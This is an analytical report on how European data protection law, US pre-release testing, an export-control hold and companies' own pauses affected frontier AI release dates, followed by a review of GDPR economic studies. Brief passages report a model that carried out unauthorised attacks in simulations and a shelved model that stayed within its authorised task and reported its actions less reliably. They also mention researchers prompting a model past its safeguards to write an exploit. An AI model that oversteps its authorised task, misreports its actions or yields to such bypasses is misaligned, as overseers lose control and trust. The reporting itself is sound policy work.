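|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Approximate number, out of 375 | 41 | 26 |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Wait for a model ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 71 days, web app only | None |
| Publicly released models delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

The study counts 68 cases, which is roughly the sum of the EU and UK numbers. A model that came late to both places therefore seems to count twice, and the number of separate models affected may not be much more than 40. The percentages also give a minor update the same weight as a flagship, and a model that arrived a week late the same weight as one that never came. The fourth row of the table is more informative about the public frontier, and by that measure Europe has hardly lagged.

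GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. It attributes nine mainly to other causes, such as shortages of computing power, missing language support and products that weren't ready. The other three fall in neither group. Companies' public explanations can be self-serving, but even if a third of the 56 attributions were wrong, regulation would still be the main cause of about 37 cases, more than half of the 68.

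Meta accounts for a disproportionate share of the delays. If a fifth of the releases in the dataset were Meta's, for instance, the other three companies' combined delay rate in the EU would be only about 7%.

Delays have also become rarer, and there were none in the first five months of 2026. That could partly be luck. At the dataset's average pace of about four releases a month, companies would have made 20 releases in that time. If each had an 11% risk of delay, the chance of no delays would be about 10%. But companies release models more often now than in 2018, and with 40 releases the chance would be about 1%. GovAI suggests that the companies have matured from research groups into businesses with compliance staff and a stronger reason to sell everywhere. Regulators have also clarified some of the rules.

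### Why data protection law and not the AI Act

The GDPR restricts what companies can do with personal data, and the text used to train a language model contains a lot of it, such as names on web pages and social media posts. GovAI identifies data protection as the main regulatory barrier, especially for training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced greater barriers than text models, perhaps because faces and voices identify people directly.

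The UK kept broadly the same data protection law when it left the EU, yet it had fewer delays than the EU. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. Language explains only part of the gap, unless many of GovAI's attributions are wrong. English-language products don't need translating for Britain, but the EU had about 15 more delays than the UK, and GovAI attributed only nine delays across both places mainly to non-regulatory causes. Similar laws can therefore affect release dates quite differently, depending on who enforces them and how clearly regulators explain them.

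GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act or any other law outside data protection caused a delay. The Act's duties on general-purpose models applied during the last ten months of the data, and no public release reached Europe late in the last five of those months. Enforcement began after the data ended, so the study can't measure its effect. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later.

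Other legal changes could move release dates in either direction. In July 2026 the European Parliament was considering changes that would make the data rules more workable for AI developers, Markeviciute (2026) reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. The EU was also reviewing its copyright law, including the copyright provisions of the AI Act, and Markeviciute thinks a rigid approach there could make the most advanced models harder to get. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, wants policymakers to take delays in access into account when they design and implement AI rules.

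### What companies held back

Meta blamed regulation most explicitly. In July 2024 it told the news site Axios that it would not release its next multimodal Llama model, which could process images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its complaint was about training on Europeans' data under the GDPR, and it still planned to release the model in the UK. A month earlier, it had paused a plan to train on European users' public Facebook and Instagram posts because Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to.

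When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it did not license the image-reading versions to people or companies based in the EU. The text-only versions remained available there, and Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with the restricted versions. The restriction mainly hurt European developers, because Meta had already finished the models and developers in most other places could download them.

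Claude 3 Opus reached Europeans later through Anthropic's consumer app than through its API. Anthropic is directly responsible for individuals' conversations in the app, whereas a business that builds its own service on the API takes on much of that responsibility. This may explain the difference, but the dates alone can't confirm it.

OpenAI's video generator Sora came out in late 2024 but was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025. Fortune (2025) attributed the delay to Europe's laws and listed earlier delays to Google's Gemini, Meta's AI assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features. Lists like this mix models with products built on them. A company can delay an assistant for legal reasons specific to phones or office software while European developers have access to equally capable models. Counting delayed products can therefore make Europe look further from the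 frontier than it is.

### Delays since August 2026

The best-documented delay since the Commission gained its enforcement powers also involves a product, Meta's Muse agent. Muse runs on a model called Muse Spark and can manage a user's email and calendar, browse the web and book appointments. Meta launched it in the US on 8 September 2026 and in Canada soon after. Vegvari reports in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (2026) that it reached Britain on 24 November, 77 days after the US launch, and began to appear in EU app stores around 7 December, about 90 days after the US launch.

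Regulation probably explains some of the wait in Britain. The CMA (2026), the UK's competition and consumer authority, says that ordinary consumer protection law applies to AI agents, so their terms must be fair and companies must not mislead customers. It began talks with Meta weeks before the launch, and Meta changed its terms and conditions as a result, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). Meta also volunteered to keep the data protection regulator informed. But Meta was introducing the agent country by country and had also reached Singapore, Mexico and Australia by late November, so Britain might have waited for part of that time even without legal concerns.

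The cause of the delay is less clear in the EU. Meta had told the Commission about the coming launch by 30 November, but it had not formally announced the rollout when the app appeared. The EU's extra wait was only about two weeks, short for a company that had withheld or delayed a quarter of its earlier releases there.

Meta kept releasing models during the European delay. Its *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) announced the company's most capable models yet on 12 October, five weeks after the agent launched in the United States and well before it launched in Europe. The delay didn't stop Meta from finishing these models, but they must have been nearly complete by September, so this is weak evidence about any longer-term effect.

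In June 2026 Apple announced a redesigned Siri for the autumn but gave no release date for the EU. Park (2026), in *Apple's New Siri AI Has No EU Launch Date Yet*, attributes this to the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms, which Apple had blamed for earlier delays. The law concerns Apple as a platform owner and has little to do with how capable the underlying model is.

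The AI Act's paperwork does not seem to have kept models off the European market in the first days of enforcement. On 7 August 2026, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported a preliminary count by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin. The lab found 39 of the training-data summaries that the Act requires and thought another 20 models should have had one. If developers had treated the summary as a precondition for release, they would have kept those 20 models out of Europe until it was ready. Fines could change how developers treat the summary, but a week of enforcement is too short to tell.

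Europeans also wait for models for reasons unrelated to their own laws. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Claude Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that British users lost access along with everyone else. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

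### From late access to slower progress

Comparing the same model's release dates in Europe and the US rules out causes that affect both places equally, such as a surge of investment. But the comparison also misses any delay that European law causes worldwide. If a company finishes a model on 1 March, spends three weeks on European paperwork and then launches worldwide on 22 March, the measured delay is zero. The 11% figure could therefore understate how often European rules delay the public frontier. It provides almost no evidence about the internal frontier, because a model on sale in the US already exists and its developer can use it for research.

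Late access in Europe could still slow the next model by leaving the developer less money to build it. Policy analyst Dean W. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers recover much of the cost of training in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Ball adds that current data centre construction assumes a more or less global market. Ball was criticising American limits that might have restricted a model to a small number of approved companies, but the argument applies to any large market that a developer can't reach.

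An ordinary European delay slows progress only slightly, however. In the earlier example of a company with a quarter of its sales in the EU, a three-month delay there set progress back by about four days. If the first months after release are worth twice as much as an average month, a 71-day delay would still set it back by only about a week. Only 11% of releases were late or withheld, so if each of those were delayed by 71 days, the average loss per release would be less than a day.

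Abandoning the EU would have a larger effect. If the same company lost all its EU sales and cut its computing power by a quarter, it would fall about two and a half months behind. The lag would stay constant if its computing power still grew fourfold a year. It would keep growing if lower sales also slowed that growth, for example because investors were less willing to fund a company with a smaller market.

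Companies seem unlikely to leave the European market. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, warns that developers might leave the UK if it imposed requirements they don't already meet, but predicts they would be more willing to comply in the EU because its market is larger. If one developer did leave the EU, its rivals would probably pick up many of its European customers and some of the revenue that would have paid for its next model, so the frontier as a whole would lose less than that developer did.

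## Pre-release testing, government holds and release cycles

A delay before a model's first release postpones all income from it, whereas a model delayed only in Europe is already earning money in America. During 2026 the US government became much more involved in the stage before first release, mostly without new legislation.

### From the end of training to release

After the main training run, a developer measures what the model can do, attacks its safeguards, repairs them and decides who gets access first. OpenAI, for instance, spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6. Developers and testers have said how long a few of these steps took.

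| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One standard evaluation by METR | Typical case | 1–2 weeks |
| Attacking and strengthening safeguards | GPT-5.6 | Several weeks |
| Judging safeguards adequate after early signs of critical cyber ability | GPT-6 Astra | 25 days |
| Building a new safeguard after a reported flaw | Claude Fable 5 | Up to 18 days |
| Access for trusted partners only | GPT-5.6 | 13 days |

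Adding these up would overstate the total, because the steps overlap with one another and with the last rounds of training. The total may well have fallen since 2023. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, seven months after it finished training. OpenAI now releases a new model about every two months, so a seven-month wait would leave it with three or four finished models waiting for release at any time.

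CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, do much of their work in this interval. They get access to models before customers do, measure dangerous abilities such as hacking, and try to get past the safeguards, but neither can block a release. By June 2026 Anthropic had worked with US government testers for nearly two years, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The accounting firm EY notes that CAISI announced further agreements with developers on 5 May. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the British institute has a more established role, but that developers take part voluntarily there too.

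Some testing comes too late to affect the model being tested. On 28 September, when customers already had GPT-6 Astra, the British institute reported that the model had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). In November OpenAI began giving outside assessors earlier access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that will examine OpenAI's models and monitoring from inside the company. Assessors who already know the systems might need less time to test a finished model.

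### Release dates since 2023

The table lists leading models by the date of their first wide release, leaving out minor versions and models that only selected partners could use.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (14 March), GPT-4 Turbo (6 November) | Claude (14 March), Claude 2 (11 July) | Gemini 1.0 (6 December) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 September) | Claude 3 Opus (4 March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (15 February), Gemini 2.0 Flash (11 December) |
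| 2025 | o3 (16 April), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Claude Opus 4 (22 May), Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November) |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 (9 July), GPT-6 Astra (September), GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Claude Fable 5 (9 June), Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) | Gemini 4 (by early December) |

The gaps between model generations did not lengthen much, if at all, as testing grew. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, but GPT-6 Astra came only 13 months after GPT-5. Anthropic's fourth generation came 14.5 months after its third, and its fifth came 12.5 months after its fourth. Google's last two gaps were about 11 months and at most 12.5 months. These comparisons are rough because version numbers are partly marketing.

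Counting smaller releases, OpenAI's average gap between models was 70 days from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026, with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in between. Over the next two releases, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the average gap was 57 to 72 days, depending on the exact date of GPT-6.2 Astra's November release. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, the average would have been 38 to 48 days, so cancelling that one release was enough to hide a possible acceleration.

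Stable intervals between releases are weak evidence that testing does not delay releases, since delaying every model by the same amount leaves the intervals unchanged. The time from the end of training to release would be a better measure, but companies rarely publish the date training ended.

### The order of June 2026

On 21 May, President Trump was due to sign an executive order on the review of frontier models. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already on their way to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and slow American developers. Politico also reported that the chief executives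 Trump wanted at the ceremony could not attend.

The abandoned draft order, which Gizmodo published in full in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, would have set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access for up to 90 days. The draft expressly ruled out using the section on this framework to create a licensing requirement. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* instead describes a mandatory 90-day review and formal powers for the government to evaluate models, neither of which is in the draft.

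The version Trump signed on 2 June has the same disclaimer, word for word, and neither version required companies to take part. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the two texts, finds two notable differences. The signed version cut the access period from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14, and gave the commerce secretary a formal role in the consultations.

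Under the White House order, the government gets a model up to 30 days before its release to "other trusted partners", a group that the developer and the government choose together. Many summaries just say 30 days before release, but the general public gets the model later than the partners do. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 with partners for 13 days. If a developer did the same after a full 30-day review, the public would wait 43 days. The review can overlap with the company's own testing, though. If that testing had three weeks left, a 30-day review would add nine days before the partners got access.

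The order covers models with advanced cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which ones qualify. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their model is covered. It also expects that wide participation could make companies feel obliged to accept a voluntary review. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans, and suggest that those that decline the review might find it harder to win government contracts.

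While officials were still designing the framework, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration was approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI complied but objected to the arrangement becoming the norm, saying that it kept the best tools from the people who needed them (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). It released the model widely on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). OpenAI had the finished model throughout those 13 days, so the request delayed public access but probably did very little to slow progress inside the company.

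### The hold on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, his administration stopped the distribution of a frontier model. The disclaimer limits only what officials may do under one section of the order, and the Commerce Department used existing export control law instead. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known American use of export controls of its kind.

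Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, from using either model in the United States or abroad (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

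| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes the controls; Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls, after 18 days |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

It is hard to judge whether the danger justified the hold. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit, but the company has an interest in that conclusion. The government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined its legal basis, so outsiders had little to compare with Anthropic's account. To end the dispute, Anthropic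 trained a new classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

Because the ban extended to Anthropic's foreign staff, it could have interfered with research as well as sales. Anthropic has not said in its account how many researchers lost access or whether any experiments stopped. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. If half the researchers had fallen back on an older model and worked 20% more slowly for 18 days, the company would have lost about two days of research. Even a complete halt over those 18 days would have set it back only about 0.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, far less than the 3.3 points needed for a good before-and-after study to detect the effect.

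Lost sales probably hurt Anthropic more than they slowed progress. The illustrative company with $40 billion in annual sales would lose about $420 million from nineteen days without its new model, and if it cut its computing budget by that amount, it would fall about four days behind. The first weeks after a launch may bring in more sales than average, which would raise both figures somewhat.

Later releases show no obvious slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, and METR's October study found that the company's research had sped up. Neither fact rules out a delay, because nobody outside Anthropic knows when it had originally planned to release its next models.

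The hold changed the terms on which Anthropic releases the models. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do so (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, assign technical staff to the testing, and set aside computing power for it.

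*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A developer that knows what happened to Fable may treat the next request much like an order. OpenAI received its request about GPT-5.6 while the controls were still in place.

### Delays that companies chose

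OpenAI imposed the longest interruptions of 2026 on itself. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after July's security failure. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, when the company wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)). It restarted the run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the company had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

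| Case | Who decided | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Access to released models | 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Wide release | 13 days |
| OpenAI's newest models | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning | At least 10 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Release | Permanent |

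The two government interventions affected access to finished models, while OpenAI's own decisions also affected training, where a delay slows the internal frontier more. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have been the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February.

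Some safety measures continue to use computing power after training resumes. OpenAI now monitors its more capable models as they train and use tools, and it estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. If monitored inference took up 30% of a developer's computing power, monitoring would take another 6%. With computing power growing fourfold a year, that would put the developer about 16 days behind. The delay would be one-off unless monitoring had to grow faster than the developer's other computing.

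On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, who heads its safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had done worse than its predecessor in evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its actions properly (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

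OpenAI kept the shelved model's base model for later versions, Jackson reports, so it lost at most some of the later training. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, less than two months after the earliest possible release date for GPT-6.1. That same month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. This is useful evidence because a company competing for customers has little reason to invent such a problem, but OpenAI gave no figure for the delay.

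The law probably contributed a little to these decisions, because SB 53 held OpenAI to its own published framework, but the company had strong reasons to make them anyway. It attributed the decision on GPT-6.1 to its own tests, and it would have needed to repair its security after July regardless of the law. It was also under considerable political pressure, and the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump.

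Jackson thinks the decision was right but that a private company shouldn't make it, because its rivals have a strong incentive to take advantage. After the news, some OpenAI users said they would switch to Anthropic. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so one company's restraint delayed the public frontier by a few weeks at most.

### What a 30-day review does to the pace

As in the earlier example of a month's testing, a review adds only a fixed lag if the developer trains its next model meanwhile. If all work on the next model has to wait, the loss of pace is

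slowdown = review time / (build time + review time)

| Time to build a generation | Lag with 30-day review, training continues | Slowdown with 30-day review, training waits | Slowdown with 90-day review, training waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 30 days | 33% | 60% |
| 180 days | 30 days | 14% | 33% |
| 365 days | 30 days | 8% | 20% |

A review of fixed length delays faster developers more. After two years, a developer that builds a generation in 180 days and has to wait for a review each time would be about 104 days behind where it would have been without the reviews. One that builds a generation in 60 days would be about 243 days behind.

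The June order belongs in the column where training continues, because it doesn't limit training or internal use. The 60-day row also overstates the slowdown for OpenAI, whose recent releases are successive versions built on one base model. Holding back one version wouldn't necessarily stop the company from preparing the next base model. OpenAI would slow by a third only if it stopped nearly all work during each review, and that would require something like a legal waiting period on using new models for research.

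A small part of the work on the next model probably waits for the current one's release, because developers learn from how customers use it and where it fails. If a tenth of the work on a 180-day generation depended on those lessons, a 30-day review would add about three days to each cycle, a slowdown of 1.6%.

### A gate with a deadline

All these figures hold only if the tester finishes on time. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that CAISI has enough resources. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, CAISI would be testing six models at once if each review took 90 days, and two if each took 30.

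Suppose two models arrived every month and the tester could review only one at a time, taking 30 days over each. After a year, 12 models would be waiting, and a new arrival would face a delay of about a year. The delay would keep growing, although each review still took 30 days and the law had not changed.

A deadline prevents this by letting the developer release the model if the tester is late. In the same example, no developer would wait more than 30 days, but about half the models would be released before testing was finished. A deadline also helps when the tester has enough staff but a few reviews take much longer than the rest. If nine reviews take 20 days each and a tenth takes 120, the average delay is 30 days. With a 30-day deadline, the average falls to 21 days.

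A strict deadline would tend to allow the release of the models that officials understand least, because a model with unfamiliar abilities takes longer to test than a routine update. A developer could also use up the testing time by providing poor access. Counting the time only from when the tester has everything it needs would deal with that, though the two sides might then argue about when that was.

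American merger law offers a reasonable compromise. Companies planning a large merger generally notify the government and wait 30 days. They may then go ahead unless officials ask for more information, which extends the wait. An AI version might let the tester extend a review once, for a stated reason and a limited time, because unlimited extensions could bring back the open-ended delay.

Such a deadline would matter only if the tester could block a release until the deadline passed. The June order sets a time limit but doesn't let officials block a release. They could do so under the export controls on Fable 5, which had no time limit. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that without formal rules, officials still intervene, but case by case and on terms nobody can predict.

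The Fable case suggests that a proper pre-release review need not have delayed Anthropic much longer. The Amazon researchers' report reached the government within three days of the launch, and Anthropic had an acceptable fix within another 18. If testers had found the same flaw before release, Anthropic could have fixed it within a 30-day window, and customers would not have lost a model they had already started to use. But testers might have missed it too, since Anthropic did so even after doubling the number of people working on cyber safeguards in the month before launch.

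## What the GDPR did to data-intensive firms

Government reviews and holds of frontier models are too recent for their long-term effects to be measured. The GDPR is much older, and economists have studied it more than any other digital regulation, so critics of AI rules often cite it. It requires firms to have a legal basis for using personal data, to keep to a stated purpose, and to correct or delete the data on request. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover.

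### The main studies

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) measured how much data firms stored and processed in the cloud. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman) studied venture capital deals. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) counted apps in Google's store. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked the outside vendors that websites use for advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) examined profits, and *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Product Innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) examined the kinds of products firms developed.

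| Study | Comparison | Period | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | EU and US customers of one cloud provider | July 2015 to March 2020 | 26% less data stored and 15% less computation by the second year |
| *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* | Ventures in the EU, the US and the rest of the world | 2014 to 2019 | 22–25% fewer deals a month; average deal up to 34% smaller |
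| Janßen and colleagues | Before and after, no comparison group | July 2016 to October 2019 | A third of apps left; new apps fell by half |
| Johnson and colleagues | Before and after, no clean comparison group | 2018 | 15% fewer vendors and 17% more concentration after a week; both back to earlier levels by the end of the year |
| Frey and Presidente | Non-EU firms that sell more or less to EU consumers | 2011 to 2020 | Technology firms' profits down 2.1%, sales unchanged |
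| Blind and colleagues | German firms in an innovation survey | To 2020 | Sales from entirely new products down 0.9%, from incremental ones up 1.8% |

The figures for venture deals and German firms come from *Innovation and the GDPR*, a critical review by Martin and von Grafenstein published in February 2026. An earlier version of the venture study estimated 17.6% fewer deals and 39.6% less money per deal, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*.

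The app study has the most dramatic result but probably the weakest design. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study likely overestimates how many apps left because of the GDPR, since it has no comparison group. Google changed its review process and removed low-quality apps around the same time. Apple's store had no similar wave of exits, and Europe accounted for less than 18% of the Google store's app revenue.

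The timing of the fall in web vendors is much better evidence, since three quarters of the fall came within two days of the GDPR's enforcement deadline. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so Google and Facebook gained share. By the end of 2018, only advertising was still clearly affected, with vendor use 6% lower and concentration 6.3% higher than before the law. However, vendor use had been growing for more than a decade, so even if it returned to its earlier level, it could still be lower than it would have been without the law. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have adjusted their compliance in response.

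The effect on profits was small and seems to have been temporary. Frey and Presidente measured each firm's exposure by the share of its industry's output sold to EU consumers. A technology firm one standard deviation more exposed than average lost about 2.1% of its profits. The effect was not significant across all industries, and from 2019 it was no longer detectable even among technology firms. One-off expenses rose while operating expenses did not, which is consistent with firms mostly paying once to upgrade their systems. Frey and Presidente do not claim that the GDPR caused the loss. *The GDPR effect*, an earlier column on the same research, put the loss at 8% across all companies targeting EU markets.

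Venture investment in Europe kept growing until 2021, so deals fell only relative to what trends elsewhere implied. The comparison may also exaggerate Europe's loss, because American investors accounted for most of it and may have invested more at home instead. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors led fewer European deals after the GDPR, and an earlier version of the paper found investors moving towards ventures closer to home. If Europe and America each have 100 deals a month and American investors move ten from Europe to America, Europe loses ten deals but the gap between the two regions is 20. A study that treated America as unaffected would report twice the real loss.

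The German survey found that firms shifted slightly from entirely new products to improvements in existing ones, without a fall in total innovation. Blind and colleagues think compliance forced firms to reorganise their data, which helped them improve products but left less capacity for new ones. Another explanation, from Martin and von Grafenstein, is that firms altered products to comply with the law and then counted the altered versions as innovations.

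### How the cloud study works

The cloud study is the most relevant to AI because it measures computation directly. Demirer and colleagues used a large provider's billing records to identify firms that had used data centres only in Europe or only in the United States before the GDPR. This gave them about 16,300 European firms and 16,400 American ones for the storage estimate. They divided the firms into 110 groups by industry and earlier cloud use, and let each group have its own trend. In simplified form, their equation is

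log(usage) = firm's usual level + trend of its group + δ × (1 if the firm is European and the date is after May 2018, otherwise 0)

The coefficient δ is the estimated effect of the law. For storage it was −0.129 in the first year and −0.257 in the second, and for computation it was −0.154 in the second year. The paper reports these as percentages, but the exact second-year falls are about 23% for storage and 14% for computation. These falls are relative to American firms, so European firms' storage may still have grown, only more slowly. Before the law, the two groups had moved in parallel. The main estimates stop in March 2020 to avoid the effects of the pandemic.

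A fall in storage doesn't show how much the law cost. To estimate that, the study uses the way firms respond to prices:

change in log(computation / data) = σ × change in log(cost of data / cost of computation)

Here σ measures how easily a firm can replace data with computation. The estimates, between 0.32 and 0.44, mean that firms can substitute one for the other only to a limited extent. If σ is 0.4, an 8% rise in the ratio of computation to data implies that data became about 21% more expensive. The study's own estimate of the average increase was 22.4%, ranging from about 29% for the smallest fifth of firms to 14% for the largest. But data was a small part of these firms' costs, so total variable production costs rose by only 0.08% in manufacturing, 0.16% in services and 0.62% in software.

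The main threat to these results is America's AI boom, which had nothing to do with the GDPR. Martin and von Grafenstein point out that American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, while Europe's stagnated. AI uses a lot of cloud computing, so American firms' use of it would probably have grown faster than European firms' even without the GDPR. If the boom alone would have opened a 10-point gap in storage, the GDPR's effect would be about 16 points instead of 26.

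They also find it odd that manufacturers cut storage by 40% and software firms by only 25%, when manufacturers presumably handle less personal data. Demirer and colleagues suggest that manufacturers depend less on data and could comply simply by using less of it. That is plausible, but one would expect a data protection law to have its largest effects where personal data matters most. Firms in countries with stricter regulators cut storage by 6 percentage points more, which would support the GDPR explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

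Other possible errors look less serious, or would make the estimate too low. European firms might have switched to other cloud providers, but the results were similar for firms that used only this one. The GDPR also covers processing, including computation. If it raised the costs of data and computation by the same proportion, the ratio between them would not change, and the study's method would detect no cost at all. The estimates also leave out multinationals and any harm to innovation. The 26% fall in storage is probably an overestimate of the GDPR's effect, while the cost estimate could be too high or too low.

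### Effects on AI firms and patents

There is less evidence specific to AI. *Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) classified AI patents from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021 by how much data the methods needed. Martin and von Grafenstein report that, after the GDPR, European companies filed 1.6% more patents for data-saving methods and 1.5% fewer for data-intensive ones, which in this classification means deep learning. Their total AI patenting fell by 1.1%. *Redirecting AI* (2025), VoxEU's summary of the research, adds that the regulation strengthened established firms.

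*The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, a student thesis by Rydfors (2025), compared Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel and found no significant effect on AI patents. The two results are compatible, because a study of five countries would be unlikely to detect a change of about 1%. Neither study has data from after 2021, so both miss the period when companies began building chatbots on language models. Patents are also a poor measure of frontier progress, since developers can keep their best training methods secret.

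Surveys suggest a larger and growing problem. In 2024, 52% of German companies told the digital industry association Bitkom that the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, up from 34% a year or two earlier. The research institute ZEW found a lower figure among German information-economy firms, but it had also risen, from 13% in 2020 to 24%. These are opinions, and many of the firms were describing trouble with using AI rather than developing it. Still, most of the econometric studies cover nothing after 2021, so they could have missed an effect that built up slowly.

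Some evidence also suggests that the GDPR helped. A 2025 study by Cao and Kretschmer, which the review discusses, found that large American financial companies with more European business invested more in AI. Complying with the GDPR had apparently forced them to organise their data, which using AI also requires. But the sample was only 11 companies, all rich and based in the United States.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

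At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT and restored access about four weeks later, after giving people more information about how it used their data and a way to object.

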